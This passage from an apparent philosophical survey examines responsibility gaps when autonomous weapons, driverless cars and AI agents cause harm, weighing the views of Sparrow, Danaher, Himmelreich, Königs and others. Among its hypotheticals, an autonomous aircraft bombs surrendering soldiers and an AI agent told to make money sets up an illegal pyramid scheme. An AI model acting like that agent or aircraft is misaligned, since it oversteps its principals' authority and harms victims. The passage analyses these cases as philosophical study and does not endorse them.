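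The same duty applies to weapons. Schieman describes Captor, an American sea mine from the 1970s that listened for Soviet submarines and launched a torpedo at them. It could not judge whether an attack was justified, so its commanders had to choose places and times that kept the danger to other ships low. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, states the duty more strictly: it is wrong to use a system in a setting where nobody can reliably understand how it will behave, and the chain of command is culpable for authorising that use.

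Sparrow would probably reply that Green's superiors were to blame because they had so many warnings. Suppose instead that a soldier with an excellent record suddenly murders a prisoner. We would blame the soldier and perhaps nobody else. If an aircraft with an excellent record does the same, its commander has the same excuse, but there is no soldier to blame. Schieman is willing to let blame fall on commanders even where this seems unfair, and writes "so much the worse for fairness". Sparrow had anticipated that answer. He concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame. (Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a senior person could accept responsibility in advance.)

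The legal doctrine may not transfer easily either. Rethinking SLIC notes that command responsibility requires an underlying crime, and a robot that cannot form a guilty intention may not be able to commit one. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, also think the present theory of command responsibility will have to change.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) returns to the claim that the commander lacks control. Himmelreich defines a commander as controlling an outcome if there is an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if the commander gave the order and would not occur otherwise. A commander who orders a reliable aircraft to bomb a particular compound therefore controls whether it bombs the compound. A commander who orders it to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets does not control whether it bombs a particular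 column, because in a similar situation the aircraft might have chosen another target or none. This commander still controls a "probabilistic outcome", namely that the aircraft flies and bombs some targets or none.

Since the aircraft must bomb either some targets or none, the commander controls only whether it flies, with all the risks that brings. Even this little control can be enough for blame, as it was for the shooter with one loaded chamber. Himmelreich imagines a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. Nobody would excuse the killer for not controlling which captive dies.

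Unlike the killer, the commander may not have bad intentions, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue leader who sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous. The climber and a ranger die. The leader has to answer for the decision, even though it may have been the right one. Himmelreich thinks commanders are in the same position, and that they can usually foresee the danger, because armies test weapons and everyone knows that weapons go wrong. His argument holds whether the aircraft mistakes the soldiers for a threat or means to murder them.

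Sparrow can accept that the commander controls whether the aircraft flies. An officer also controls whether to send a human pilot, and knows that pilots occasionally commit crimes, but we do not usually blame the officer for the pilot's crime. Himmelreich leaves open when a commander would be blameworthy as well as answerable. But he seems to show that if the commander is blameless, it is because sending the aircraft was a reasonable risk, not because the commander lacked control.

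### The machine

The remaining candidate for blame is the aircraft itself. Sparrow argues that whoever is morally responsible for a crime must be a fitting target for punishment, and that punishment has to make the offender suffer. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would not be punishment if the robot did not mind. Frustrating just any of its goals would not be enough either, because a grieving relative would hardly be satisfied to hear that the robot was "suffering" because it could not play chess online.

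Sparrow proposes a test of whether a machine can really be punished. Suppose we punish the aircraft and then discover that another one dropped the bomb. If the punishment was real, we should feel that we have seriously wronged the aircraft and owe it compensation. A machine that passed this test would be a moral person. There would be little point in sending it to war to spare human soldiers, because we ought to care about its death as much as theirs.

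The Gradient's essay argues instead that a robot could deserve blame without being able to feel pain. A robot that deals with people in war has to learn from its mistakes, including moral ones, and criticism from people is useful evidence of a mistake. So engineers should give it "machine guilt", an internal state that represents that it did wrong and how serious the wrong was, and that makes it revise how it judges similar actions. Blaming someone means marking their action as wrong and asking them to acknowledge it. The essay concludes that a robot with machine guilt would deserve blame, because it could do wrong and acknowledge it.

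The essay accepts that treatment which causes no harm may not strictly count as punishment, so it uses the term "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a robot to express condemnation. It argues that this could still deter, teach and restore trust, which are among the usual reasons for punishing people. On this view, if our only remaining reason for wanting the robot to suffer is that we enjoy making wrongdoers suffer, that is a poor reason.

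Some evidence suggests that people would blame a machine. In an experiment that The Gradient describes, participants had to find at least seven objects in a room, and a robot called Robovie wrongly insisted that they had found only five. Afterwards, 65% held Robovie at least somewhat accountable, whereas nobody held a vending machine accountable. But the experimenters were secretly controlling Robovie, so the result also shows how readily people blame a machine for what a person made it do.

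Sparrow allows that punishment meant to reform an offender might not require suffering, so he could accept that punishment* is useful, but he would still say that it fails his test. If engineers corrected the wrong aircraft, they would have wasted some time but would owe it no apology. In Strawson's terms, too, adjusting a robot until it behaves better is managing it, not resenting it. The Gradient even suggests that engineers could design robots that correct themselves as soon as someone tells them they have done wrong, with no punishment*. That would be a good feature in a weapon, but it would not give the dead soldiers' relatives anyone to blame.

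Companies offer another model, because we often hold a company responsible although it has no body or feelings of its own. List (2021) argues in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that companies and some AI systems are both agents in a real sense. For List, an agent has states that represent how things are, states that set goals, and the ability to act on both. Companies meet these conditions through the way people organise themselves, and robots through electronics.

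People can be responsible for what such an agent does if they carried out the action, authorised it or designed the system. But List argues that their shares of the blame may not add up to what a human would deserve for the same act. He thinks blaming the company itself might have closed the gap after the 1987 ferry disaster. He suggests that an AI system could bear responsibility in the same way, provided it is a moral agent and not merely one that pursues goals.

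This is a difficulty for Sparrow's argument, because a company does not suffer either. He could answer that a company consists of people who can understand what it did wrong and who may feel the effects of a fine. List himself notes that a company's actions depend on what its members do, while an AI system's designers normally only create it. Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, conclude that the differences make companies the wrong model for AI.

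On List's view, an army could blame the aircraft in Sparrow's example only if the aircraft really could reason about right and wrong. He wants regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are moral agents or someone has agreed to take on liability for them. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, given the technical difficulties. The liability option would still leave open who deserves blame.

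### Child soldiers and the space in between

Sparrow argues that a machine could be autonomous enough to excuse its commander but not enough to deserve blame, and that child soldiers are already like this. They make decisions, and the adults who send them into battle do not fully control what they do. But the children do not understand the moral significance of killing, or why punishment should follow it, so it would be wrong to punish them as adults. The argument does not depend on unreliability, since a child assassin might be more likely to kill the right person than a bomb dropped from a great height.

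Sparrow concludes that there is a region between devices with little or no autonomy, whose users are responsible for what happens, and full moral agents, who are responsible for their own actions. The boundaries on both sides are blurred. He expects machines to enter this region fairly easily and then stay there for the foreseeable future.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* describes a weapon that makes genuine decisions without being responsible for them as an "incoherent conception". Robillard (2017), in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong*, argues that if the weapon is not an agent in the morally relevant sense, it is a collection of human decisions stored in software, much like an office full of people following procedures. The people who contributed are then responsible to the extent that they knew or should have known about the harm and could have acted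 differently. If none of them could have known, the harm was an accident, as when any other weapon fails unforeseeably. If the weapon is an agent, it is responsible itself, and it may also have rights that we violate by reprogramming it or making it fight.

The charge of incoherence seems too strong, because a seven-year-old with a rifle makes real decisions and is not responsible for them as an adult would be. Sparrow also foresaw this move. He remarks that we tend to treat anything between a thing and a full agent as one or the other, and that children show why this is not always convincing. Robillard allows for degrees too, since he would hold the weapon responsible in proportion to its autonomy. Still, his account of human responsibility does not depend on what sort of thing the weapon is. We can ask what the commander knew and could have done whether the commander sent a dog, a child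 or a missile.

Simpson and Müller use the child soldiers to make this point. They accept that children can cause deaths for which no one is fully responsible. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys in Britain abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible. But Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and made them fight, is plainly responsible for the killings those children committed, as are his adult lieutenants. Giving a weapon to someone who lacks the competence to use it is negligent, like handing a learner the car keys and letting them drive off alone. They say that anyone who deploys a nearly autonomous robot that kills unjustly is negligent in the same way.

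This is a good reply to Sparrow's comparison, but it is hard to reconcile with the rest of their argument. Arming children is always wrong, whereas Simpson and Müller think it can be right to deploy a robot that puts civilians at less risk than human soldiers would. Suppose the aircraft meets that standard, has passed every test and has flown for years without incident, and then bombs the surrendering soldiers. Its commander is not like Kony, or even the careless driving instructor. Unless the programmers or the regulators were negligent, nobody is to blame. Simpson and Müller's account of tolerance levels suggests that an army could accept this in exchange for fewer deaths, while Sparrow thinks it would be wrong to send the aircraft at all.

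## Whether it matters that no one can be blamed

Suppose Sparrow is right that nobody deserves blame when the aircraft bombs the surrendering soldiers. Premise (4) says that this is a serious moral cost, on top of the deaths themselves. The best-known account of that cost comes from Danaher, whose argument for a retribution gap has six steps:

- (a) When an agent causes harm, people want to punish that agent or someone responsible for it, and many moral and legal philosophers think this is right.
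- (b) As robots spread, they will cause more harm.
- (c) So people will want to punish robots, or the people who made them.
- (d) But neither the robots nor their makers will deserve it.
- (e) If people want to punish someone and nobody deserves punishment, there is a retribution gap.
- (f) So the spread of robots will open retribution gaps.

Retribution means punishing wrongdoers because they deserve it, in proportion to what they did. For Danaher, a person deserves it only if they intended the harm or were reckless or grossly negligent, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. There can therefore be a retribution gap without a responsibility gap. If an engineer skips a routine check and a delivery robot then kills a pedestrian, the engineer is culpable but may not deserve prison.

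Step (d) also covers cases in which the makers did something wrong, because blame is spread across large teams. Suppose two hundred people built the delivery robot and each was slightly careless. Each might deserve a reprimand, but two hundred reprimands do not add up to the sentence a reckless driver would get for the same death, and giving that sentence to any one of them would be unfair. Danaher considers whether building any highly autonomous machine that could do harm should count as gross negligence. He rejects this because we do not treat the makers of other useful devices that way, and because it would punish people for things they could not reasonably have expected.

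Compensation is easier to arrange, because the money is worth the same to the pedestrian's family whoever pays it. A substitute cannot take on deserved punishment, because nobody who believes in retribution would think justice had been done if a volunteer served the sentence.

### Whom people want to punish

There is good evidence that people like to punish. Danaher cites studies suggesting that all human societies do it, that people will accept a loss to punish someone who breaks a group's norms, and that punishing activates the brain's reward circuits. He relies most on experiments by Carlsmith and Darley, which found that people fit punishment to how bad the act was and how blameworthy the offender was. People often say they favour deterrence but punish as a retributivist would. They also tend to reject alternatives such as restorative justice if these leave no room for deserved punishment.

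This does not quite prove step (c). If people care about how blameworthy an offender is, they should want to punish less when they learn that nobody was to blame. Some may calm down, as Strawson would expect of anyone who accepts an excuse, but others apparently stay angry. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans, slashed their tyres and braked hard in front of them, as Kraaijeveld recounts in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2019).

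People may also be content to blame the robot. In a 2006 study by Kim and Hinds that Danaher describes, people held a delivery robot more responsible the more autonomy it had, and less responsible if it explained what it was doing. Another study found that people held robots more responsible the more human they looked. If blaming the robot satisfies people, their desire for retribution is met. Danaher compares this to Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in a British sitcom, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. But whether a robot deserves blame shouldn't depend on how it looks or whether it explains itself, so people who felt satisfied would be fooling themselves. A manufacturer could even take advantage of this by making robots that look human and don't explain what they are doing, so that customers blame the robot instead of the company.

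Recent experiments give some support to that worry. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) found that describing an AI system as an agent led people to assign less responsibility for its mistakes to the company that made it, even among people with more experience of AI.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports a different pattern. Participants rated how far a human user and an AI system had caused a harm and deserved blame for it. Some versions added a developer, who had either ignored evaluation results for profit or never run any evaluations. Participants judged the two kinds of developer similarly. Adding a developer lowered the ratings of the user, significantly so when the AI had a medium degree of agency, but hardly changed the ratings of the AI. So people can blame a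 machine and still look for a human to blame, but they may blame one human less when another is involved.

The answers also depend on which candidates for blame the experimenters offer. In the three experiments of *The Double Standard of Ownership* (2025), participants judged both an owner and a piece of property that could act for itself, and never blamed the property more than the owner. The paper suggests that people asked about only one candidate might blame whichever one they were given. It also cites studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for similar accidents.

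*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) compares how mock jurors divide fault when they can and cannot assign some of it to the AI. It also reviews other experiments, which had mixed results. In one, people assigned roughly similar blame to a human, a group and a robot. In another, when a human and an automated driver sharing control both made mistakes, people blamed the automated driver less. In a third, people held developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected the developers to pay more.

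This suggests that people will usually find someone or something to blame, though it can't show who deserves blame. Misdirected blame is therefore a more realistic danger than an unsatisfied desire to blame.

### When nobody deserves punishment

A retributivist can reply that a retribution gap is no injustice, because justice requires that people who deserve punishment get it, and here nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher accepts this, but he thinks the moral problem is what people may do when they still want to punish someone. They may make a scapegoat of an engineer or a manager, or let a company direct their anger at its robot, and a retributivist has as much reason as anyone to object.

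Danaher also fears for the rule of law. If courts keep telling angry people that nobody is guilty, those people may lose trust in the courts and seek punishment outside the law. The third consequence he describes is an opportunity for those who want criminal justice to reduce harm instead of giving people what they deserve. If more harms have no culprit, the public may be readier to listen to them.

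Kraaijeveld thinks Danaher gives the desire for retribution too much credit. Danaher points out that many philosophers endorse retribution, and Kraaijeveld replies that if their arguments rest on the intuition that wrongdoers should suffer, an evolutionary explanation undermines them. Following the philosopher Isaac Wiegman, he argues that anger evolved because punishing people had useful consequences, such as deterring repeat offences. Anger makes punishment seem right whatever its consequences. But we would feel this whether or not it was true, so the feeling is no evidence that it is true. Kraaijeveld concludes that when a robot does harm and nobody is to blame, we should treat the urge to punish like an implicit bias, which we can partly control and have a duty not to act on.

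This seems right as advice, but Danaher could agree with it. His worry about scapegoats does not depend on the urge being justified, and if it is unjustified, acting on it is even worse. The debunking argument may also weaken one of the main reasons for objecting to scapegoats. We feel that it is wrong to punish an innocent person even when it would deter others, and that feeling may have evolved for its useful consequences too.

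### A crime without a criminal

Criminal law has most trouble with retribution gaps, because serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a hypothetical user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people through a freelancing site to register a company and organise meetings. The user is shocked to find that within weeks the scheme has regular gatherings and a small cult to inspire its followers.

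The law treats someone who unknowingly takes part in a crime as an "innocent agent" and looks for the person who used them. In an old English case, a man called Saunders poisoned an apple and gave it to his wife, who ate some and gave the rest to their child. The child died. The court convicted Saunders of murder but did not convict his wife, because she knew nothing about the poison. In the pyramid scheme, the hired workers may be in the wife's position, but the planner in Saunders's position is a program with no legal personhood and no guilty mind. The program's user intended nothing illegal, and its developer did not foresee the scheme.

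The paper works through five such scenarios, assessing the liability of the user, the agent, the developer and the hired workers in each. Of its twenty verdicts, one is clearly liable, ten are possibly liable, depending on what the party knew or intended or whether it was negligent, and nine are not liable. Five of those nine verdicts concern the AI agent, and in one scenario the user may be guilty but cannot be identified, so the count does not mean that nine crimes have no culprit.

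The pyramid scheme is the clearest case of a responsibility gap, though even there what the user did matters. Someone who gives an agent a credit card and an open-ended order to make money, and then does not check on it for weeks, has probably been negligent. Negligence could support a claim for compensation but would not usually be enough to convict someone of fraud, so the investors might recover their savings and still see nobody punished.

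### Four gaps and what they cost

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the lack of a culprit the culpability gap, and think it is only one of four problems. Their example is a crash involving a car whose driver relies on software from several companies, trained partly on data from other drivers and approved by a public agency. Each of them may have contributed to an avoidable crash that none of them could have predicted. If people can often excuse themselves this way, they will have less reason to be careful and victims will be less likely to get compensation. People may also start to feel helpless about wrongs in general.

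The doctor who cannot explain a program's diagnosis illustrates the moral accountability gap, which harms relationships. When people can ask one another for reasons, they come to trust each other, notice how their actions affect others, and understand their own choices better. An opaque program makes this harder, and so does a company that keeps the program's workings secret to protect its business.

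A public accountability gap arises when officials cannot explain their decisions to citizens. Some US states used digital systems to allocate welfare benefits, and the private contractors behind them could not or would not say why the systems had failed. Much of the discretion that caseworkers once had over such decisions has passed to programmers and data analysts whom the public never sees. Citizens lose protection against abuses of power, and someone whose file contains an error may not know where to complain. The agency also loses a chance to learn from its mistakes.

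The active responsibility gap concerns forward-looking duties, and it results in harm that someone should have prevented. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe a manager at an IT company who sincerely believes that its products make life more comfortable and that limiting their effects on privacy or political freedom is someone else's job. They also describe soldiers who know the law of war but use an AI weapon illegally because they lack training or cannot resist pressure from their superiors.

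These costs are real, but only the culpability gap is directly relevant to premise (4). The other gaps can exist even when somebody is clearly to blame. The manager, for instance, may be culpable for neglecting a duty. Some of these gaps also don't depend on machine autonomy. A benefits program that follows fixed rules and learns nothing can still leave a claimant without an explanation.

### What harm a gap would do

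In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) asks defenders of premise (4) to say exactly what is bad about a culpability gap. The most obvious answer is that people who cannot be blamed have no reason to be careful. Königs argues that blame, a duty to pay damages and punishment can all discourage carelessness, and that a gap would remove none of them where they are needed. An engineer who sends out a vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks is still to blame if it injures someone, however autonomous it is. Only people who took proper care would escape blame, and deterring them would serve little purpose. Königs also doubts that anyone has shown when gaps occur.

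This is a strong reply, but it assumes that people know what proper care is. Königs admits that with new and unpredictable technology it is often hard to say how much effort an engineer should put into looking for risks, so we will sometimes blame the wrong people and excuse the guilty. He treats this as a difficulty in finding out who is responsible, not a responsibility gap. That is correct, but the effect on incentives may be much the same, because a company that expects a court to accept "nobody could have known" has less reason to look for risks.

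Sparrow gives another answer, that it is disrespectful to kill people when nobody can answer for their deaths. Königs thinks an army could show respect in other ways, such as building monuments to the people its weapons killed, holding a minute's silence, or using whatever weapon kills the fewest civilians. And if we had to choose between expressing respect and saving one life, he thinks we should obviously save the life. He applies the same reasoning to self-driving cars and industrial robots. His point about saving lives is convincing, but his suggestion of monuments is less so, because a grieving family would not learn from a monument who made the decision or why.

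Königs also considers whether a gap is bad because it frustrates people's desire to blame someone. He finds it odd to wish for more blameworthiness in the world just to satisfy this desire. People deserve blame only if they have behaved badly, and it is hard to see why a death would be less bad if it had also involved bad behaviour.

### Doing without blame

Some philosophers would give up much of our practice of blaming people, because they deny that anyone deserves blame just for having done wrong, whether or not the blame does any good. In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) does not rely on that view, but takes from it the question of what blame achieves. In her account, blame is mainly meant to encourage responsible behaviour and to get people to repair the harm they do. She argues that it often does both badly. For example, it can make people with addictions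 less likely to change, and it can teach people to avoid being caught instead of caring about the harm.

Her best example comes from the philosopher Bruce Waller. Toyota once blamed and fired workers who made mistakes on the assembly line. Workers therefore hid small faults or blamed others, and the cars came out with multiple defects. The company then stopped blaming individuals for mistakes and began to welcome reports of problems. Its cars became known for their quality. Air traffic control made a similar change, and the error rate fell dramatically.

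If blame has these effects, it may be a mistake to insist on a culprit for every harm an AI system does. An engineer who expects to be blamed for a crash has a reason to keep quiet about a near miss. But Toyota's approach worked because workers reported what had gone wrong, so an AI company that followed it would have to be much more open about failures than many companies are. Toyota also had a reason to want fewer defects, since faulty cars hurt its reputation. A company whose system mostly harms strangers may feel less of that pressure. The lesson is also hard to extend to someone who uses an AI agent to hurt people on purpose. Gogoshin agrees that such a person should not get away with it, though she thinks justice need not involve retribution.

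### Handing tragic choices to machines

Danaher, who described the retribution gap in 2016, argued in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that some gaps are welcome. The argument is about tragic choices, in which two obligations conflict and neither cancels the other. Suppose a doctor can save an 80-year-old patient or a 50-year-old patient, but not both. Even if the doctor chooses well, the duty to the other patient remains.

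Danaher explains this with a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. If I believe I married on a Friday and then find out it was a Saturday, nothing remains of my first belief. But if I want to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York, and I go to Aruba, I may still regret missing New York. Williams thinks moral conflicts are like conflicts between desires, because something remains of the obligation we fail to meet.

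People cope with such choices in three ways. They can persuade themselves that there was no real conflict, which is comforting but false. They can make the choice and accept responsibility for it, which takes courage and may bring guilt or unfair blame. Or they can delegate it, as two farmers do when they ask an arbitrator to divide a disputed field. Delegation often works well, but it moves the burden to someone else. Facebook's content moderators, for example, spare users traumatic material by looking at it themselves. A machine can take over the choice without suffering, but in Danaher's view we get the full benefit only if we then stop looking for a person to hold responsible.

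Danaher would delegate only tragic choices, only to reliable systems, and not so often that people lose the ability to make moral decisions. He also considers whether drawing lots would do just as well. It might for three sailors on a raft that can carry only two, but a hospital system dividing its budget among many treatments needs to weigh a lot of evidence.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation does not remove responsibility. If hospital managers let a program allocate the budget and something goes wrong, they are as responsible as if they had allocated it themselves. Danaher replies that a decision to delegate can be blameless even if the resulting choice is painful, as when the farmers go to the arbitrator. He adds that it is often unfair to blame people for tragic choices, so delegation may help to break the habit of blaming them.

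That last reply also limits what the argument can show. Under Himmelreich's definition, a responsibility gap exists only if a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. If a human manager would not have deserved blame for the same allocation, then the program has not created a gap. Danaher has good reasons for not blaming people over tragic choices, but they apply whether or not a machine is involved. They do not apply to the bombing of prisoners, which was not tragic in this sense because the aircraft could simply have spared them.

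People may also call a choice tragic when it was merely convenient. After it emerged that Facebook's advertising system had helped spread antisemitic adverts, the company promised changes but denied responsibility for the past, citing the system's complexity. Critics call this agency laundering, because the company controlled the system and made money from it. As a safeguard, Danaher would require an open discussion of whether a choice really is tragic before anyone delegates it.

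Delegation can even make a tragic choice harder to avoid. In 2016 ProPublica reported that a program used in US courts to predict reoffending gave false warnings about Black defendants more often than about white ones. The debate that followed showed that several reasonable standards of fairness cannot all be met at once. A judge can leave this conflict vague, but the designer of a program has to decide which standard to give up, even if the program may relieve the judge of that choice.

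### Safety against blame

Premise (4) is hardest to defend when the system that leaves nobody to blame also prevents harm. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, reported in 2026 that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

On the assumptions least favorable to Waymo, a culpable driver caused all 100 crashes and nobody is to blame for any of the 18. Preferring human drivers would still mean accepting 82 extra injury crashes so that there was always a person to blame. That is very hard to defend, especially to the people who would be hurt.

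The company did the analysis itself and has an interest in the result, which also depends on the human drivers chosen for comparison. But the argument does not depend on a figure as high as 82%. If the true reduction were 40%, there would still be 40 fewer crashes in every 100 to weigh against the lack of anyone to blame.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object to deciding the question by counting injuries, because a lower total can hide unfairness to particular people. Driverless cars could make the roads safer on average but more dangerous for cyclists. Simpson and Müller's approach avoids this by also requiring that the risk to each person be low. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accept that some culpability gaps are tolerable, but reply that this approach assumes we already know what reasonable care is. Engineers and courts have long experience of what to expect from a bridge, but they are still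 working out what to expect from a system whose behaviour depends on its manufacturer, its programmers and its users. So a good safety record does not show that the company took enough care to prevent the crashes that still happen.

People can have safer cars and still have some kinds of accountability. A company can explain a crash, pay the victims and change its software even if none of its staff deserves blame. Regulators can restrict where the cars drive without first finding a culprit.

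## The case that there is no responsibility gap

The dispute over premise (4) assumes that nobody is to blame for some of the harms machines cause. Many philosophers deny this, or doubt that anyone has described a convincing case. Friedman (2024), in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes these sceptics from people who accept that gaps exist but see little need for concern. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the sceptical view "deflationism" and find it unsatisfactory.

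The sceptics reject different steps of the argument, and their conclusions can look contradictory. When a careful company's machine injures someone, some hold that nobody is responsible and nobody needs to be, while others hold that dozens of people are responsible. Both can be right because they use "responsible" in different senses.

### Accident or negligence

The simplest argument is that blame depends on whether the people who built, sold and used the machine took proper care. If someone did not, that person was negligent (or worse) and is to blame. If everyone did, the harm was an accident, and an accident does not call for blame.

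Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer took this line in *Technologically blurred accountability?* (2018). As Löhr reports in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, they regard standard examples such as Matthias's lift and the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg as accidents, for which we should not expect to find a culprit. (The Uber case may be one of negligence, because the car's human driver eventually pleaded guilty to endangerment.) *Responsibility Gaps* gives their two conditions for a gap. It must seem fitting to hold someone to account for the harm, and there must be either no suitable person or nobody who deserves as much blame as the harm seems to call for. An accident fails the first condition, at least once we know it was an accident.

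Königs uses the same division to challenge believers in the gap. The claim that a machine's autonomy excuses careless or malicious people is very implausible, and even Sparrow seems to accept that negligence is blameworthy. If autonomy does not excuse such people, a gap can arise only where everyone took proper care. Believers in the gap would then have to specify some conduct that is blameless when an autonomous machine does the damage but blameworthy when an ordinary machine does it, and Königs thinks nobody has done so.

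*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge handbook, disputes the control condition as Matthias and Sparrow use it. The chapter interprets them as saying that it is unfair to blame people for events they could no longer influence once the events were under way. Its counterexample is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver has no control during the seizure, but knew that one was possible, could weigh that risk against the wish to drive, and chose to get in the car. The chapter concludes that the driver is responsible, and that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon and the owner of a self-driving car are in the same position. They cannot predict what the machine will decide, but the kinds of accident it can cause are limited and familiar, and anyone who uses a self-driving car should know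 that it might hit a cyclist.

This is a good argument against requiring control at the moment of the harm, although premise (1) need not require that, since a drunk driver also lacks such control and can still be responsible. The argument is weaker at showing who deserves blame. If a doctor has told one driver not to drive and has cleared another after ten years without a seizure, both drivers know that a seizure is possible, but most of us would blame only the first. Similarly, a passenger in a driverless taxi knows that it might hit a cyclist, but so does a passenger in an ordinary taxi, whom we do not blame for the driver's mistakes. The chapter also allows that there may be a gap if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

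### Ten harms in ten million trips

Much of this depends on what it means to foresee a harm. Suppose a driverless taxi company expects, from its tests, one serious injury per million trips. It plans ten million trips next year, so it expects ten serious injuries. The chance of a serious injury on any particular trip is only about one in a million, and the company has no idea which trips will go wrong. But if the trips are independent, the chance of a year without a serious injury is about 1 in 22,000.

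When a taxi breaks a pedestrian's back, the company cannot say it had no idea such a thing would happen. It knew what kind of harm to expect and roughly how many cases there would be, though not which particular ones. That seems enough to meet the epistemic condition. Even people who are clearly to blame rarely foresee more than this. Someone who drops bricks off a motorway bridge, for example, is to blame even though they do not know whose windscreen will break.

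A company can predict that its driverless taxis will injure people without having done anything wrong, just as a government can predict that people will die on a new motorway. Whether the company is culpable depends on whether the risk was reasonable. Suppose the taxis are expected to seriously injure ten people, human drivers would have seriously injured forty on the same trips, and no affordable change would bring the number below ten. Then running the taxis seems reasonable, and the company can foresee all ten injuries without deserving blame for any of them.

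Now suppose that the company skipped a test that would have led it to fix a fault, cutting the expected number of injuries from ten to four. The company is culpable for taking an unnecessary risk. If ten people are injured, it may be impossible to say which six the fix would have saved. Each victim can say only that there was a 60% chance of being one of them. The company's decision to skip the test would have been just as careless if three or fifteen people had been injured.

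Foreseeing the kind of harm therefore supports blame for taking the risk, provided the risk was unreasonable. It also supports blame for each injury only if luck can affect how much blame someone deserves, which is an old dispute. Many people blame a careless driver more if a child happens to be in the road, and they can blame the company for the injuries as well as the risk. People who think luck should make no difference will blame the company equally whether it injures fifteen people or nobody. Himmelreich's argument that a commander controls the risk, though not the particular deaths, leaves the same question open.

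The example also suggests an answer to Königs. Suppose a second taxi company has human drivers and the same safety record. It hires and trains its drivers carefully, but ten people suffer serious injuries, eight of them because a driver was speeding or looking at a phone. Those eight drivers are to blame, not the company. The company then replaces its drivers with software that is equally safe, and takes just as much care over it. There are again ten serious injuries. The company is as blameless as before, but it no longer has drivers, so nobody is to blame for the eight injuries that would previously have been a driver's fault.

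In this example, no one is to blame because the machine now does a job in which people used to do wrong, not because its autonomy excuses anyone's behaviour. Königs was looking for such an excuse, but a responsibility gap might arise without one.

A sceptic can reply that these eight injuries are now accidents, like injuries from a burst tyre. That may be right, but the two sides then agree about what everyone did, knew and could have prevented, and disagree only about whether such an injury still seems to call for blame. A sceptic who shows that it doesn't has shown that no blame is missing, which is close to rejecting premise (4).

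### When the blame is smaller than the harm

Königs says he is considering cases in which responsibility disappears entirely. The handbook chapter likewise treats finding one responsible person as enough to refute the gap, but it accepts that machines can reduce a person's share of responsibility. A soldier who shoots the wrong man with a pistol is wholly or largely responsible. If the soldier instead approves a strike because a faulty drone misidentified the target, most people would hold the soldier less responsible.

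Believers in the gap can therefore say that the sceptics have refuted only its most extreme form. Köhler, Roughley and Sauer's own definition covers cases in which people deserve some blame but too little. Suppose an engineer at the taxi company skips a minor check, which raises the expected number of injuries from ten to eleven. This small lapse might deserve no more than a stern conversation, even though it could leave someone permanently unable to walk.

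The same mismatch arises without AI, which is a problem for this reply. A driver who glances at a phone for one second and hits a child has also done something small with a terrible result. AI changes the scale, because an engineer's lapse may go into every car in the fleet, while a driver's lapse affects one journey. If the fleet made a billion trips instead of ten million, the skipped check would injure a hundred people on average. But an engineer who knows this has a reason to be much more careful, so the lapse would no longer be minor. The mismatch is worst when many people each make a small mistake and none can tell what the others have neglected.

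### Different kinds of responsibility

Daniel Tigard's *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* rejects the assumption that a shortage of blame is a shortage of responsibility. Tigard follows Strawson and later writers in treating responsibility as a varied set of practices. We blame people, but we also ask them for reasons, expect apologies, and draw conclusions about their characters, and one of these practices may fit a case that another does not.

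If a driverless taxi injures someone, for instance, perhaps nobody deserves resentment, but an engineer may still owe the victim an explanation of what the car did. The company's response may also show what sort of company it is, even if the injury was not its fault. So people can still do more than absorb the loss.

*Responsibility Gaps* objects that one kind of responsibility cannot always stand in for another. Even a good explanation does not give redress to victims who need it. In the terms used for the argument from blame, Tigard's point is that accountability often remains when culpability does not. That makes the loss in premise (4) look smaller, because victims may get much of what they want. But one could accept everything Tigard says about explanations and still think that no one is culpable for some harms.

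A deeper disagreement may underlie this debate. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace the debate to the question of whether being responsible comes before holding people responsible. On one view, facts about a person's abilities, control and knowledge decide whether they are responsible, and our practices ought to follow those facts. Sparrow, Danaher and Himmelreich reason this way, although they reach different conclusions. On the other view, which Oimann and Tollon attribute to Tigard, our practices of holding one another responsible are what make people responsible, so a new machine is a reason to adjust those practices. Oimann and Tollon found no author who holds this second view and believes in the gap.

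An obvious objection to the second view is that practices can be mistaken. Toddlers would not deserve blame for their tantrums even if everyone began to blame them. Defenders of the view usually answer that a response must also be fitting. But blaming toddlers seems unfitting because they lack control and understanding, so Matthias could repeat his question about engineers. Changing a practice so that there is always someone to blame would not show that the person deserves it.

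### What people decide about machines

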